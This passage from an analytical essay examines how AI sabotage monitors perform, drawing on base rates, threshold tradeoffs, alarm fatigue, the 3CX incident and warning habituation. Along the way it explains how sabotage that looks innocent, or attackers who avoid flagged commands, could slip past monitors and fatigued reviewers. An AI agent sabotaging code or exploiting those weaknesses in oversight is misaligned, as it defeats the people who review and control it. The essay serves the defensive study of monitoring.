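The share of warnings that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, 48% of the example monitor's warnings would be correct, but at one in a million, only about one in 22,000 would be. Experiments and benchmarks use much higher base rates, because researchers include plenty of harmful cases to have something to measure. In the browser game that Wauters analyzed, about 34% of commands were threats, and at that rate 96% of the same monitor's warnings would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes this as a general problem with tests of AI monitors, because precision, its term for predictive value, depends on how common harm is, and benchmarks make harm far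 more common than it is likely to be in real use. A score that includes precision is therefore of little use for predicting how a monitor will perform in deployment.

### Sensitivity and the threshold

Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% without missing more sabotage, as in the example above, is difficult. In signal detection theory, moving the threshold, the cutoff score for a warning, reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a more sensitive detector, whose scores for sabotaged and harmless changes overlap less.

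*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates such an overlap with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either.

This estimate of the tradeoff assumes that the scores of harmless and sabotaged changes each follow a bell curve with the same spread. If a monitor flags 90% of sabotage and 2% of harmless changes, the centers of its two curves are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. The table shows the effect of changing only that monitor's threshold, again with 10 sabotaged changes among 10,000.

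| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate | False warnings | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 10% | 98% | 999 | 1% |
| As in the example | 2% | 90% | 200 | 4.3% |
| Strict | 0.1% | 60% | 10 | 37% |
| Very strict | 0.01% | 35% | 1 | 78% |

A stricter threshold can make most warnings correct, but the monitor then misses most of the sabotage. To catch 90% of sabotage with a 0.1% false alarm rate, developers would need a more sensitive monitor, one whose score distributions for sabotaged and honest code are about 4.4 standard deviations apart.

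The slower second pass of Anthropic's monitor, which includes written reasoning, probably makes the system better at telling attacks from harmless actions, as well as stricter about what it flags. According to a summary of the company's tests by the website gu-log (2026), the quick first pass missed 1.8% of the artificial attempts to smuggle data out, while the two passes together missed 5.7%. The full system had a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Under the bell-curve assumption, tightening the quick pass to match that rate would have left it catching about 79% of the attempts, compared with the full system's 94.3%. Even so, if one action in 1,000 were an attempt of this kind, only 19% of the full system's warnings would be correct. At one in 10,000, about 2% would be.

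Where should the threshold go? Lowering it slightly catches a little more sabotage and flags a few more harmless changes. This is worthwhile as long as

base rate × extra detection × cost of a miss > (1 − base rate) × extra false alarms × cost of a false alarm

At the best threshold the two sides are equal, which means that

extra detection ÷ extra false alarms = [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

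Swets and colleagues give a fuller version, which adds the benefit of correctly staying silent to the loss from a false alarm, and the benefit of a correct warning to the loss from a miss. The larger the right-hand side, the stricter the threshold should be. The rarity of sabotage therefore calls for a strict threshold, while the large loss from missing it calls for a lenient one.

If one change in 1,000 is sabotaged, the first ratio on the right is 999. Suppose a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm. The two ratios then cancel out, and the best threshold is the score that sabotaged and harmless changes are equally likely to get. At that threshold, the example monitor would flag about 95% of sabotaged changes and 5% of harmless ones, and only 2% of its warnings would be correct. A well-chosen threshold can therefore give a low predictive value when misses are very harmful, provided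 that someone properly checks every warning.

People rarely know the costs well enough to use this rule. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors that read an AI agent's internal activity, describes a simpler alternative in which developers choose the largest false alarm rate they can tolerate, then look for the threshold that catches the most harm within that limit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* argues that the limit depends on how much people can review. It cites Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who assumed that people could review only 2% of an agent's runs. If one run in 1,000 is harmful and a team reviews the full 2%, its monitor's predictive value cannot exceed 5%, however good the monitor is.

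A monitor can stay within a limit on its average false-alarm rate and still raise many false alarms in particular kinds of work. If it flags 0.4% of harmless actions overall, it might flag 5% of harmless database changes, and a developer who works on databases all day would get false warnings at more than ten times the overall rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that developers could set a separate limit for each group of tasks, but they would need enough harmful and harmless examples from each group, and the paper's own test data often had too few.

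Some monitors also cannot meet a strict limit on false alarms. Suppose a monitor scores changes from 1 to 10 and gives 1% of harmless changes a 10. No threshold can separate these from sabotaged changes that also score 10, so the monitor's false alarm rate is at least 1% unless it never issues a warning. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this minimum a saturation floor. With a 1% floor and one sabotaged change in 1,000, at most about 9% of warnings would be correct.

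### When checking a warning pays

Suppose that the monitor flags a command in the billing project and the reviewer can either approve it or check it first. Checking has a cost, mostly time and delay. It brings a benefit only if the warning is correct, so it pays when

predictive value × loss averted > cost of the check

When the predictive value is 4.3%, checking a warning is worthwhile only if catching the sabotage averts a loss more than 23 times the cost of the check. The loss need only be about twice the cost when the predictive value is 47%. If a check costs $10 of a programmer's time, the company spends about $230 on checks for each correct warning at a base rate of one in 1,000, $2,200 at one in 10,000, and $220,000 at one in a million.

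A check that might miss the sabotage prevents less loss, on average, than the sabotage would cause. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed only 39% of the silent defects. If reviewers confirmed correct warnings at that rate, the sabotage would have to be about 2.6 times as harmful to justify a check as it would if checks always exposed it.

By this rule, ignoring warnings can be sensible. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that computer users who reject security advice are behaving rationally. Following advice takes effort from every user, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, advice that takes more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does. For phishing, in which fake websites trick people into giving up their passwords,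 Herley estimated an average loss of 2.2 minutes per user per year. Spending a minute a day inspecting web addresses would take 164 times as long.

His example of browser certificate errors is closer to a monitor's warnings. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the intended site, and the browser displays a warning when something is wrong with the certificate. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone, and concluded that practically all of them were false alarms, caused by problems such as expired certificates on legitimate sites. Malicious sites mostly avoided the warning by not using certificates at all.

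That last detail complicates the case for ignoring warnings. Herley himself says the false alarms are no reason to abandon certificates. If attackers avoid whatever sets off an alarm, the alarm may do some good even though it never catches anyone, and its predictive value doesn't measure that benefit. A monitor could deter attackers in the same way if people who plant instructions for agents learn which commands it flags. But they have reason to avoid those commands only if they expect someone to act on the warnings, and they have little reason to expect that once reviewers routinely approve flagged commands.

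Herley also warned against reasoning from the worst case. If one user in 300 becomes a victim, the worst outcome is 300 times as bad as the average one, and people reasonably care about the average. For sabotage, the loss in the rule should be the average over all correct warnings, including those about minor or easily reversed damage. A security team that uses the loss from the disaster it fears most will conclude that reviewers should check everything.

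Still, Herley's figures don't carry over easily to coding agents. He was criticizing advice to be careful all the time, whereas a monitor picks out particular cases to check. In the 10,000-change example, reviewers would make 209 checks instead of 10,000. The possible losses are also much larger. Herley put total US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per internet user. A single command that sends out a company's customer records could cost it millions. With a loss of $1 million, a $10 check would be worth making even if only one warning in 50,000 were correct.

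The reviewer bears little of that loss. Herley noticed a similar split in online fraud, where banks typically covered the stolen money and customers were asked to do the work of preventing the theft. Suppose a leak of the billing project's records would cost the reviewer the equivalent of $200 in embarrassment and extra work, and stopping to check would cost $10 in delay. At a predictive value of 4.3%, checking saves the company an expected $43,000 but the reviewer only $8.60. Ignoring the warning is therefore reasonable for the reviewer but terrible for the company and its customers. A developer working alone on a personal project bears most of the loss, so the two calculations give much closer results.

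Reviewers are also unlikely to know the predictive value, and they may have to estimate it from their own experience alone. If that value is 4.3%, there is a 41% chance that a reviewer's first 20 warnings will all be false. If only one change in 10,000 is sabotaged, there is a 64% chance that the first 100 will all be false. A reviewer who has seen only false warnings could conclude that the monitor is worthless, and would have no evidence from those warnings to the contrary.

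## How false alarms weaken the response to true ones

People who have heard many false alarms respond to later alarms less often and more slowly, even when those alarms are correct. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect. Wiczorek and Meyer trace it to the way engineers design alarms for dangerous work, setting thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. Most alarms are then false, and the people who hear them lose trust in them.

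Reviewers learn from false alarms to take later warnings less seriously, which can be sensible for someone who has seen only false ones. But a correct warning usually looks just like the false ones before it, so reviewers give it only as much attention as the average warning deserves.

An experiment on Western Australian magpies helps separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of repetition. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm*, researchers played the birds eight alarm calls in a row, with or without a snake present. After the first call, the birds spent 59% of their time on the lookout without a snake and 72% with one. After the eighth, the figures were 9% and 56%. Repetition alone didn't make the birds stop responding, since those with a snake nearby stayed fairly vigilant. The comparison is imperfect because a bird that has spotted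 a snake has good reason to stay alert whatever it hears.

### Answering alarms in proportion to the odds

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

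Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove true, is a poor strategy. Suppose people can't tell a true alarm from a false one until they respond. The alarms they answer are then a random sample. If 25% of alarms are true, someone who has learned the odds perfectly and answers 25% of all alarms will, on average, dismiss three out of four correct warnings.

The same reasoning applies to a reviewer deciding how many warnings to check. If all warnings look alike, either all are worth checking or none are, so the reviewer should check all or none unless there is time for only some. In the earlier example, each check was worth about $43,000 to the company, yet a reviewer who set the share of warnings checked equal to their 4.3% predictive value would skip 96% of them.

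People may match because they are rationing their attention between the alarm and their main task, or because they think they see a pattern in which alarms are real. Whatever the reason, it changes which monitor works best. If a reviewer matches, compliance with correct warnings equals the predictive value, so the share of sabotage stopped becomes

detection rate × predictive value

The table applies this to the monitor from the previous section, assuming that one in 1,000 changes is sabotaged. The last column also assumes that a check always exposes sabotage.

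| Threshold | Detection rate | Predictive value | Stopped if the reviewer matches | Stopped if the reviewer checks every warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 98% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| As in the example | 90% | 4.3% | 4% | 90% |
| Strict | 60% | 37% | 22% | 60% |
| Very strict | 35% | 78% | 27% | 35% |

The thresholds rank in opposite order for the two kinds of reviewer. A developer who picks a lenient threshold as a precaution gets excellent protection from a reviewer who checks everything and almost none from one who matches. With a matching reviewer, no threshold for this monitor would stop more than about 28% of sabotage.

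The two lenient rows are extrapolations, because Bliss and colleagues tested no alarms that were true less than 25% of the time. If only 1% of alarms were true, people might well stop responding altogether. A reviewer can see the flagged command, and so may do better than picking warnings at random if the correctly flagged commands look more suspicious than the others. Sabotage that looks innocent would remove that advantage.

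Reviewers also have more trouble learning how often warnings are correct when nobody reports the outcome. A reviewer who dismisses a warning without checking may never find out that it was correct, and may remember it as another false alarm. Suppose that 40% of a monitor's warnings are correct and that a reviewer checks them all at first. If the reviewer then checks only 40% of warnings to match that rate, and counts every unchecked warning as false, only 16% will seem correct. Checking 16% in the next round lowers the apparent figure to about 6%, so the reviewer nearly stops using the monitor even though it is as accurate as before. Reviewers could avoid this by counting only the warnings they had checked, but few people keep such careful records.

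### Checking the alarm, but slowly

False alarms also slow people's responses. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) describes a laboratory study of how a warning's predictive value affects response time, in which people who had repeatedly met false alarms were slower to respond. A delay of a second or two might matter to a pilot, but it hardly matters to a code reviewer, because the agent waits for the reviewer's answer. The delay is still informative, because it may mean the person is looking at the evidence before answering.

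Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured speed and accuracy. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge lower on the screen. The researchers deliberately designed the gauge so that students needed mental arithmetic to tell whether its value had left the safe range. This happened in half of the 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when they noticed.

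One group worked without help, and a second heard a spoken alert that was always right. The third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials, so it was correct 56% of the times it sounded. The fourth group's alert never sounded in a normal trial but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students with a faulty alert which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had been right.

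| Group | Agreed with correct alerts | Agreed with false alerts | Time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No alert** | – | – | 0.91 s |
| **Always right** | 96% | – | 0.41 s |
| **Many false alarms** | 93% | 35% | 1.69 s |
| **Many misses** | 100% | – | 0.37 s |

For the groups with an alert, the times cover only the failures that it caught.

Students who heard many false alarms still agreed with 93% of the correct alerts. If they had matched their rate of agreement to the share of alerts that were correct, they would have agreed with about 56%. Dixon and colleagues infer from the slow responses that these students agreed only after double-checking the gauge. However, the students also accepted about a third of the false alerts. Although the alert never missed a failure, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alert, scoring 2.0 standard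 deviations against 3.0 on the scale used earlier for monitors.

These students heeded nearly all the correct alerts, while those in the earlier experiment by Bliss and colleagues ignored many. Ease of checking seems a likely part of the reason, though the studies differed in many other ways, and the later study's alerts were more accurate than some of those in the earlier one. In the later study, the gauge was on the same screen, the failure stayed visible until someone reported it or the trial ended, and students had at least 18 seconds to decide. They also learned at once whether they had been right. A reviewer who has to trace a flagged command through several unfamiliar files has few of these advantages and often gets no feedback.

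### Whether people also stop trusting silence

On Meyer's analysis, compliance (acting on a warning) should depend only on how often the warnings are correct, and reliance (trusting the absence of a warning) only on how often silence is correct. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, the sound is poor evidence of a fire, but if the alarm has never missed a fire, its silence is still good evidence that there isn't one.

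The students who heard many false alarms, by contrast, apparently kept watching the gauge even when the alert was silent. They had no need to, because their alert never missed a failure. Even before any alert, their average error in the joystick task was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students who had a perfect alert or none. Missed failures did less damage. Students whose alert missed most failures relied on it less, as they should have, but responded to the alerts they did get as quickly as students with a perfect one. The scanning experiment by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, described earlier, produced a similar asymmetry.

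Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Frequent alerts may keep drawing attention to the gauge. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is error-prone without distinguishing between the two kinds of error. Or people may check the gauge in advance so they can judge the next alert faster, although these students were slower. Each group had only eight students, and Dixon and colleagues caution that one such result cannot settle whether compliance and reliance come from separate mental processes.

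False alarms can lead a conscientious reviewer to doubt that unflagged changes are safe and to check them more closely. The reviewer may then catch sabotage that the monitor missed, but will have less attention for the flagged changes, which included nine of the ten sabotaged changes in the earlier example.

### Alarms at the bedside

Hospitals have had this problem for decades. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris et al., 2014) describes a patient whose heart stopped in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

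Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five San Francisco intensive care units during March 2013. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Some had trivial causes, such as a patient brushing their teeth, which can produce a signal that looks like a deadly rhythm.

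One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's readings, accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurses judged, so the 88.8% figure would probably be different in another month. Similarly, one unusual project might produce a large share of an AI monitor's false warnings. Another patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, mostly because of a lasting heart condition. The staff could have adjusted the alarm settings to account for it.

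Accuracy also varied widely among the six types of alarm. About 68% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, were correct, compared with 3% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. A nurse who learned a separate response to each type would take fibrillation alarms seriously, but one who had learned only the overall average, about one correct alarm in nine, would badly underrate them. A reviewer could likewise underrate a monitor's reliable warnings about stolen passwords if they appear in the same format as its unreliable warnings about unusual file names.

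Even correct alarms often called for no action. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device kept correcting it. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. With the false alarms included, only about one tachycardia alarm in 300 signaled an episode that needed treatment. Staff presumably learn from whether alarms are useful as well as whether they are correct. If so, reviewers may learn to ignore a code monitor that accurately reports minor breaches of the rules almost as readily as one that is wrong.

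Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) did so in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, using 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments, and their results are less worrying. In the two busier departments, an alarm went off every 30 seconds on average. Staff still confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds, compared with a median of 132 seconds for low-severity alarms.

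More alarms slowed the response to severe ones surprisingly little. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the typical confirmation time, although the true number could be anywhere from 67 to 1,000. For low-severity alarms, about five extra alarms an hour added a second. At those rates, 120 more alarms an hour, about the average in the busier departments, would delay the response to a severe alarm by roughly a second and to a low-severity one by 25 seconds.

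This is evidence against a simple version of the cry wolf effect, in which a large number of alarms weakens the response to all of them. The staff seem to have protected their response to severe alarms by letting the mild ones wait. But the study compared busy hours with quiet ones, and staff who had grown used to false alarms over several years would be used to them in both. Johansson and colleagues also measured how soon someone confirmed an alarm, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone examined the patient. A code reviewer can likewise confirm a warning within seconds without examining the code.

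### Why the effect is sometimes weak

Research on driving is similarly mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites Breznitz, among others, for the view that people are likely to ignore a system with too many false alarms. In some of the simulator studies it cites, drivers complied less with collision warnings of this kind, but in others compliance stayed about the same as the number of false alarms varied. In the paper's own second experiment, participants spotting hazards in moving road scenes ignored the warnings from both the more reliable and the less reliable system. This suggests that responses may not track reliability as closely as they did for the students who matched. It doesn't suggest that false alarms are harmless, because people who already ignore the more reliable system can hardly comply less with the other.

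One study it mentions even found a benefit from false alarms. Drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a critical event. This makes sense for driving, because drivers are supposed to be watching the road anyway and can see a danger ahead without the alarm.

The same reasoning may explain much of the disagreement among these studies. False alarms should do the least damage when people can see the danger for themselves, as a driver can and as the students with the gauge could with some effort. They should do more damage when people have little other evidence and must abandon other work to check the alarm. Labels that separate severe alarms from mild ones may also limit the damage, provided that the severe ones are more often correct.

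Reviewers of AI agents are less able than drivers to notice danger on their own. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw without a warning, so people who ignore a monitor's warnings can't count on spotting the harm themselves. But reviewers have more time than drivers, because the agent will wait, and they can often get a second opinion. Whether a second opinion helps depends on its quality, as a software company found out in 2023.

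### The 3CX alerts

3CX makes software for business phone and video calls over the internet. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, the company had more than 600,000 customer companies and 12 million users. In March 2023, attackers slipped malicious code into 3CX's desktop app, which reached customers as an official update with a valid signature. The security firm CrowdStrike linked the attack to a North Korean group. Although no AI agent was involved, the people who received warnings about the app had to weigh an automated alarm against software they trusted, much as a reviewer of AI-generated code does.

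On March 22, a SentinelOne security product began flagging and blocking 3CX's app. Customers asked about this on 3CX's support forum. According to The Stack's *What CISOs need to know about the “3CX” software supply chain attacks* (2023), a member of the support staff replied that 3CX had no control over the antivirus program's decisions, so "it's not exactly our place to comment." TechTarget reported that forum moderators appeared to blame a SentinelOne error and sent customers to SentinelOne for help.

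3CX did check the warning. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) cites Nick Galea, the company's chief executive, who told the news site The Register that his team had run the app through VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus engines. The scan found no threat, so the company judged the alert to be false, which Galea said was "not unusual for VoIP apps," meaning apps for internet calls. The team repeated the scan a few days later and got the same result.

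Galea's remark about such apps illustrates the cry wolf effect, since earlier false alarms about similar software had made another one seem likely. The clean scan that then seemed to confirm a false alarm was weak evidence. SentinelOne had reacted to what the program did when it ran, and Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* reports that tools relying on signatures, the known traces of earlier malware, missed the attack. If the alert had a 50% chance of being right and the scan could recognize 20% of new malicious programs, a clean result would lower the chance of an attack only to about 44%. If the scan could recognize 95%, a clean result would lower it to about 5%. Repeating the same scan a few days later added little, since it would probably miss whatever it had missed the first time.

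Agreement between different detectors would have been better evidence than reports from a hundred SentinelOne customers, whose alerts all come from the same detector. According to Fortinet, another security company, multiple products began to report odd behavior by the app on March 22. Galea's account mentions only the SentinelOne alert, so it is unclear how much 3CX knew about the others at the time.

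Many customers came to the same conclusion as 3CX. Fortinet says that organizations took the behavior for a false positive and set exceptions in their security software, which let the app run. The security firm Huntress offers a more sympathetic explanation in *Contextualizing Events & Enabling Defense*. The early alerts removed companies' phone software with few details about why, and businesses restored it because they needed to answer the phone. On this account, people overrode the alarm partly because they distrusted it, but also because doing so solved an immediate problem and the alert gave them no strong reason to tolerate the disruption.

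CrowdStrike published its findings on March 29, a week after the first detections. Galea said that 3CX understood the extent of the breach only after CrowdStrike supplied full details. The next morning, 3CX confirmed the problem and acknowledged that antivirus companies had flagged the app and in many cases uninstalled it. 3CX's later *Security Incident Update* dates the first reports to March 29 and omits the earlier alerts.

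It is hard to say how much harm the lost week caused. 3CX maintained that the vast majority of systems with the malicious files never received the later stages of the attack. The Stack reported that Huntress alone had found the compromised program on 2,783 of the roughly 8,000 computers it monitored that ran 3CX. The decision is also being judged in hindsight. Galea had a reputation to protect when he explained it, and news stories rarely cover the many times a company runs a scan, calls an alert false and is right.

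Afterward, 3CX promised a formal plan for handling alerts. It now runs a forum called Security / Anti Virus Alerts, where customers can post a warning and staff say they will raise it with the company whose product issued it.

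## How repetition and rarity reduce attention

A reviewer can trust a monitor completely and still overlook the content of its warning. People pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation, even when every warning is correct. People are also more likely to overlook what they are searching for when it rarely appears. Reviewers of coding agents face both problems because they see many similar requests and very little sabotage.

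### Attention falls from the second viewing

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from 1970. According to the theory, people form a mental model of something when they first see it, then unconsciously compare what they see later with that model. Their response weakens if the match is close, but a mismatch brings their attention back.

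Attention to a repeated warning starts to decline almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. They found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further after that.

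Repetition seems to weaken people's response to warnings even when the content is alarming. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each. The warnings produced more activity than the screenshots in a few brain regions, including one that other research links to anticipating bad events. But in those regions, the response to warnings weakened about as fast as the response to screenshots. People still responded more strongly to new screenshots than to repeated ones, so general tiredness probably doesn't explain the decline.

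Vance and colleagues followed 15 people over a working week. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times. An eye tracker counted fixations, the brief stops the eyes make while viewing an image. The average fell from 9.1 fixations per viewing on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth.

Attention recovered only partly overnight. Within a day, the number of fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or roughly 0.75 by the fourth viewing. People regained 0.37 of a fixation overnight, about half of what they had lost. In the brain scans, recovery was clear on the second, third and fourth days but not on the fifth.

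Half of the warnings in this experiment were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance changed. A warning might gain a warning symbol or a red background, or it might jiggle or grow as it appeared. Fixations on these warnings fell about a third more slowly than fixations on the unchanging ones within a day, and about a fifth more slowly across days. Changing the appearance slowed habituation but didn't prevent it, and didn't improve overnight recovery.

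### Three weeks of permission requests

Someone who only glances at a familiar warning may still recognize it and do the safe thing. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that measured what 102 students did in response to warnings on their own Android phones.

Each weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps from an online store. The researchers ran the store but told the students they had no connection with it and couldn't vouch for its apps. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these rules, and they knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

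At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warnings changed refused 76%. The changing warnings came in 16 versions, half of them animated, and the store rotated the set every four days.

This experiment resembles action approval more closely than most warning research does. The box stayed the same from one app to the next, but the permissions inside it changed, so students had to read the list every time. A developer approving an agent's commands has the same task. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, about 70 each over the whole experiment, while some of Anthropic's testers saw 50 requests in one sitting. The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

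Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true for the students with changing warnings, who went on refusing most risky apps. That is a good argument that the warnings' appearance made a difference, but it doesn't show that habituation caused all of the 32-point fall among students whose warnings stayed the same. Some of the 11-point fall among students with changing warnings could also have come from learning that the warnings didn't matter.

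In this experiment, more than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, so students had frequent reminders of what to look for. Reviewers of coding agents would have far fewer reminders.

### How routine prompts dull the response to rare warnings

A reviewer may see a sabotage warning only once or twice a year and still be habituated to it, because habituation to other messages can spread to a new one that looks similar. Psychologists call this generalization. It is likely in software, where designers deliberately give all the messages in a program a consistent look.

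*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this online with 600 people. They had ten seconds to decide whether each picture of Batman was a photograph or a drawing, and they lost part of a bonus for every mistake. After each picture, they had to dismiss a small box reporting their score. Each person also saw one security message. For some it came after the first picture, before any score boxes, and for others it came after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 boxes.

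Four of the possible messages imitated Firefox browser messages. Two looked like the score box, and two looked quite different. The table converts the odds that Vance and colleagues report into percentages.

| Security message | Looked like the score box | Accepted after no score boxes | Accepted after 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share your location** | Very similar | 25% | 46% |
| **Install a browser extension** | Similar | 25% | 39% |
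| **Open a file containing macros** | Different | 13% | 8% |
| **Save a program** | Different | 3% | 3% |

People accepted the similar-looking requests more often after dismissing the score boxes, though the result for the extension was borderline. The small change for files with macros, which are programs inside documents, could easily be due to chance. People also moved the mouse faster over the security messages that came late, a sign that they were paying less attention.

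To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People who saw the duck after 14 score boxes dismissed it no faster than people who saw it at the start. The researchers acknowledge that participants may still have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. The messages also differed in both content and appearance. People may think saving an unknown program is a bad idea however many boxes they have dismissed.

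A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds two field experiments and another brain-scanning study. It concludes that designers can reduce the carryover by making warnings look different or require a different response. It also argues that the carryover is unconscious and may occur even when people can tell a warning from an ordinary notification. If so, training reviewers to recognize the monitor's warnings wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

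Repetition is a serious problem for tools that put a monitor's warning inside the usual permission request. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of those requests, so a warning with the same layout and "approve" button reaches people who are in the habit of approving. A separate design with a different way of responding should help, but only while it stays unusual. The example monitor in the earlier section produced 209 warnings for every 10,000 changes, so a team that handles thousands of changes a week would soon find the special design as familiar as the ordinary one.

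### Override rates in browsers

By 2013, laboratory studies had made security researchers pessimistic about warnings. *Alice in Warningland*, published that year by Akhawe and Felt, used anonymized reports from Chrome and Firefox to measure how people responded to more than 25 million real warnings. The table shows the share of warnings that people overrode.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
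|---|---|---|
| **Site spreads malicious software** | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| **Site is a phishing page** | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| **Problem with the site's certificate** | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded five of the six kinds of warning most of the time, far more often than the laboratory work had suggested. Differences in accuracy probably explain part of the pattern. The lists behind the malware and phishing warnings contained very few errors, whereas harmless mistakes by website owners often set off certificate warnings.

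Chrome's users overrode certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox's users, which the warnings' accuracy can't easily explain. Their design is an obvious possible reason. Firefox's warning showed a policeman and had the word "untrusted" in its title, and users had to click three times to get past it, compared with once in Chrome.

Akhawe and Felt doubt that the number of clicks needed to override a warning mattered much. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to override and Firefox's took one, yet people overrode Chrome's more often. About 85% of people who reached Firefox's final confirmation box for certificate errors confirmed. People seem to decide once and then click through the remaining steps.

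Other differences between the browsers account for some of the gap. Chrome blocked certain important sites when their certificates failed, so its users could not choose to heed a warning there. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered exceptions. Someone who avoided one suspicious site but visited another nine times would have an override rate of 50% in Firefox, which warned once about the second site, and 90% in Chrome, which warned every time. For the same behavior, the Chrome user would also see five times as many warnings and might become used to them.

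A later field experiment in Chrome provided better evidence for the effect of design. A new certificate warning that visually steered people toward the safe choice raised the share who heeded it by nearly 30 percentage points.

The browser data also provide slight evidence of habituation. Chrome users overrode the most common certificate error more often and faster than any other.

| Certificate error in Chrome | Share of warnings | Override rate | Time by which about half had been overridden |
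|---|---|---|---|
| **Unknown issuer** | 56% | 81.8% | 1.7 s |
| **Wrong site name** | 25% | 62.8% | 2.2 s |
| **Expired** | 18% | 57.4% | 2.7 s |

But these errors also differ in how much users expect them. A site with an unknown issuer sets off the warning on every visit, so its regular users expect it. An expired certificate usually appears on a site that worked the day before, and the surprise may be what makes people stop.

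Programmers may be more likely than most people to ignore warnings. On Linux, an operating system popular with technical users, people overrode 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows. Linux offers no special protection against phishing, so lower risk doesn't seem to justify the difference. However, the pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, and Akhawe and Felt had no data on individual users' skills.

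### Making people read the decisive line

Since extra clicks do little, designers have tried to direct people's attention to the text that should determine their decision. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, call features that do this attractors. Some of their attractors were purely visual, and others temporarily blocked the risky option.

To test what people notice after habituation, researchers had participants answer the same dialog repeatedly, then changed the text in one field. Only 14% recognized the change immediately, according to a summary by Vance and colleagues. A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied how often the dialog appeared. Showing it more often cut the share of people who noticed the change immediately by about two-thirds.

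A reviewer faces roughly the same situation when an agent's fifty-first request contains a harmful command. The dialog box looks the same as before except for one line, and an attractor would have to make the reviewer read that line.

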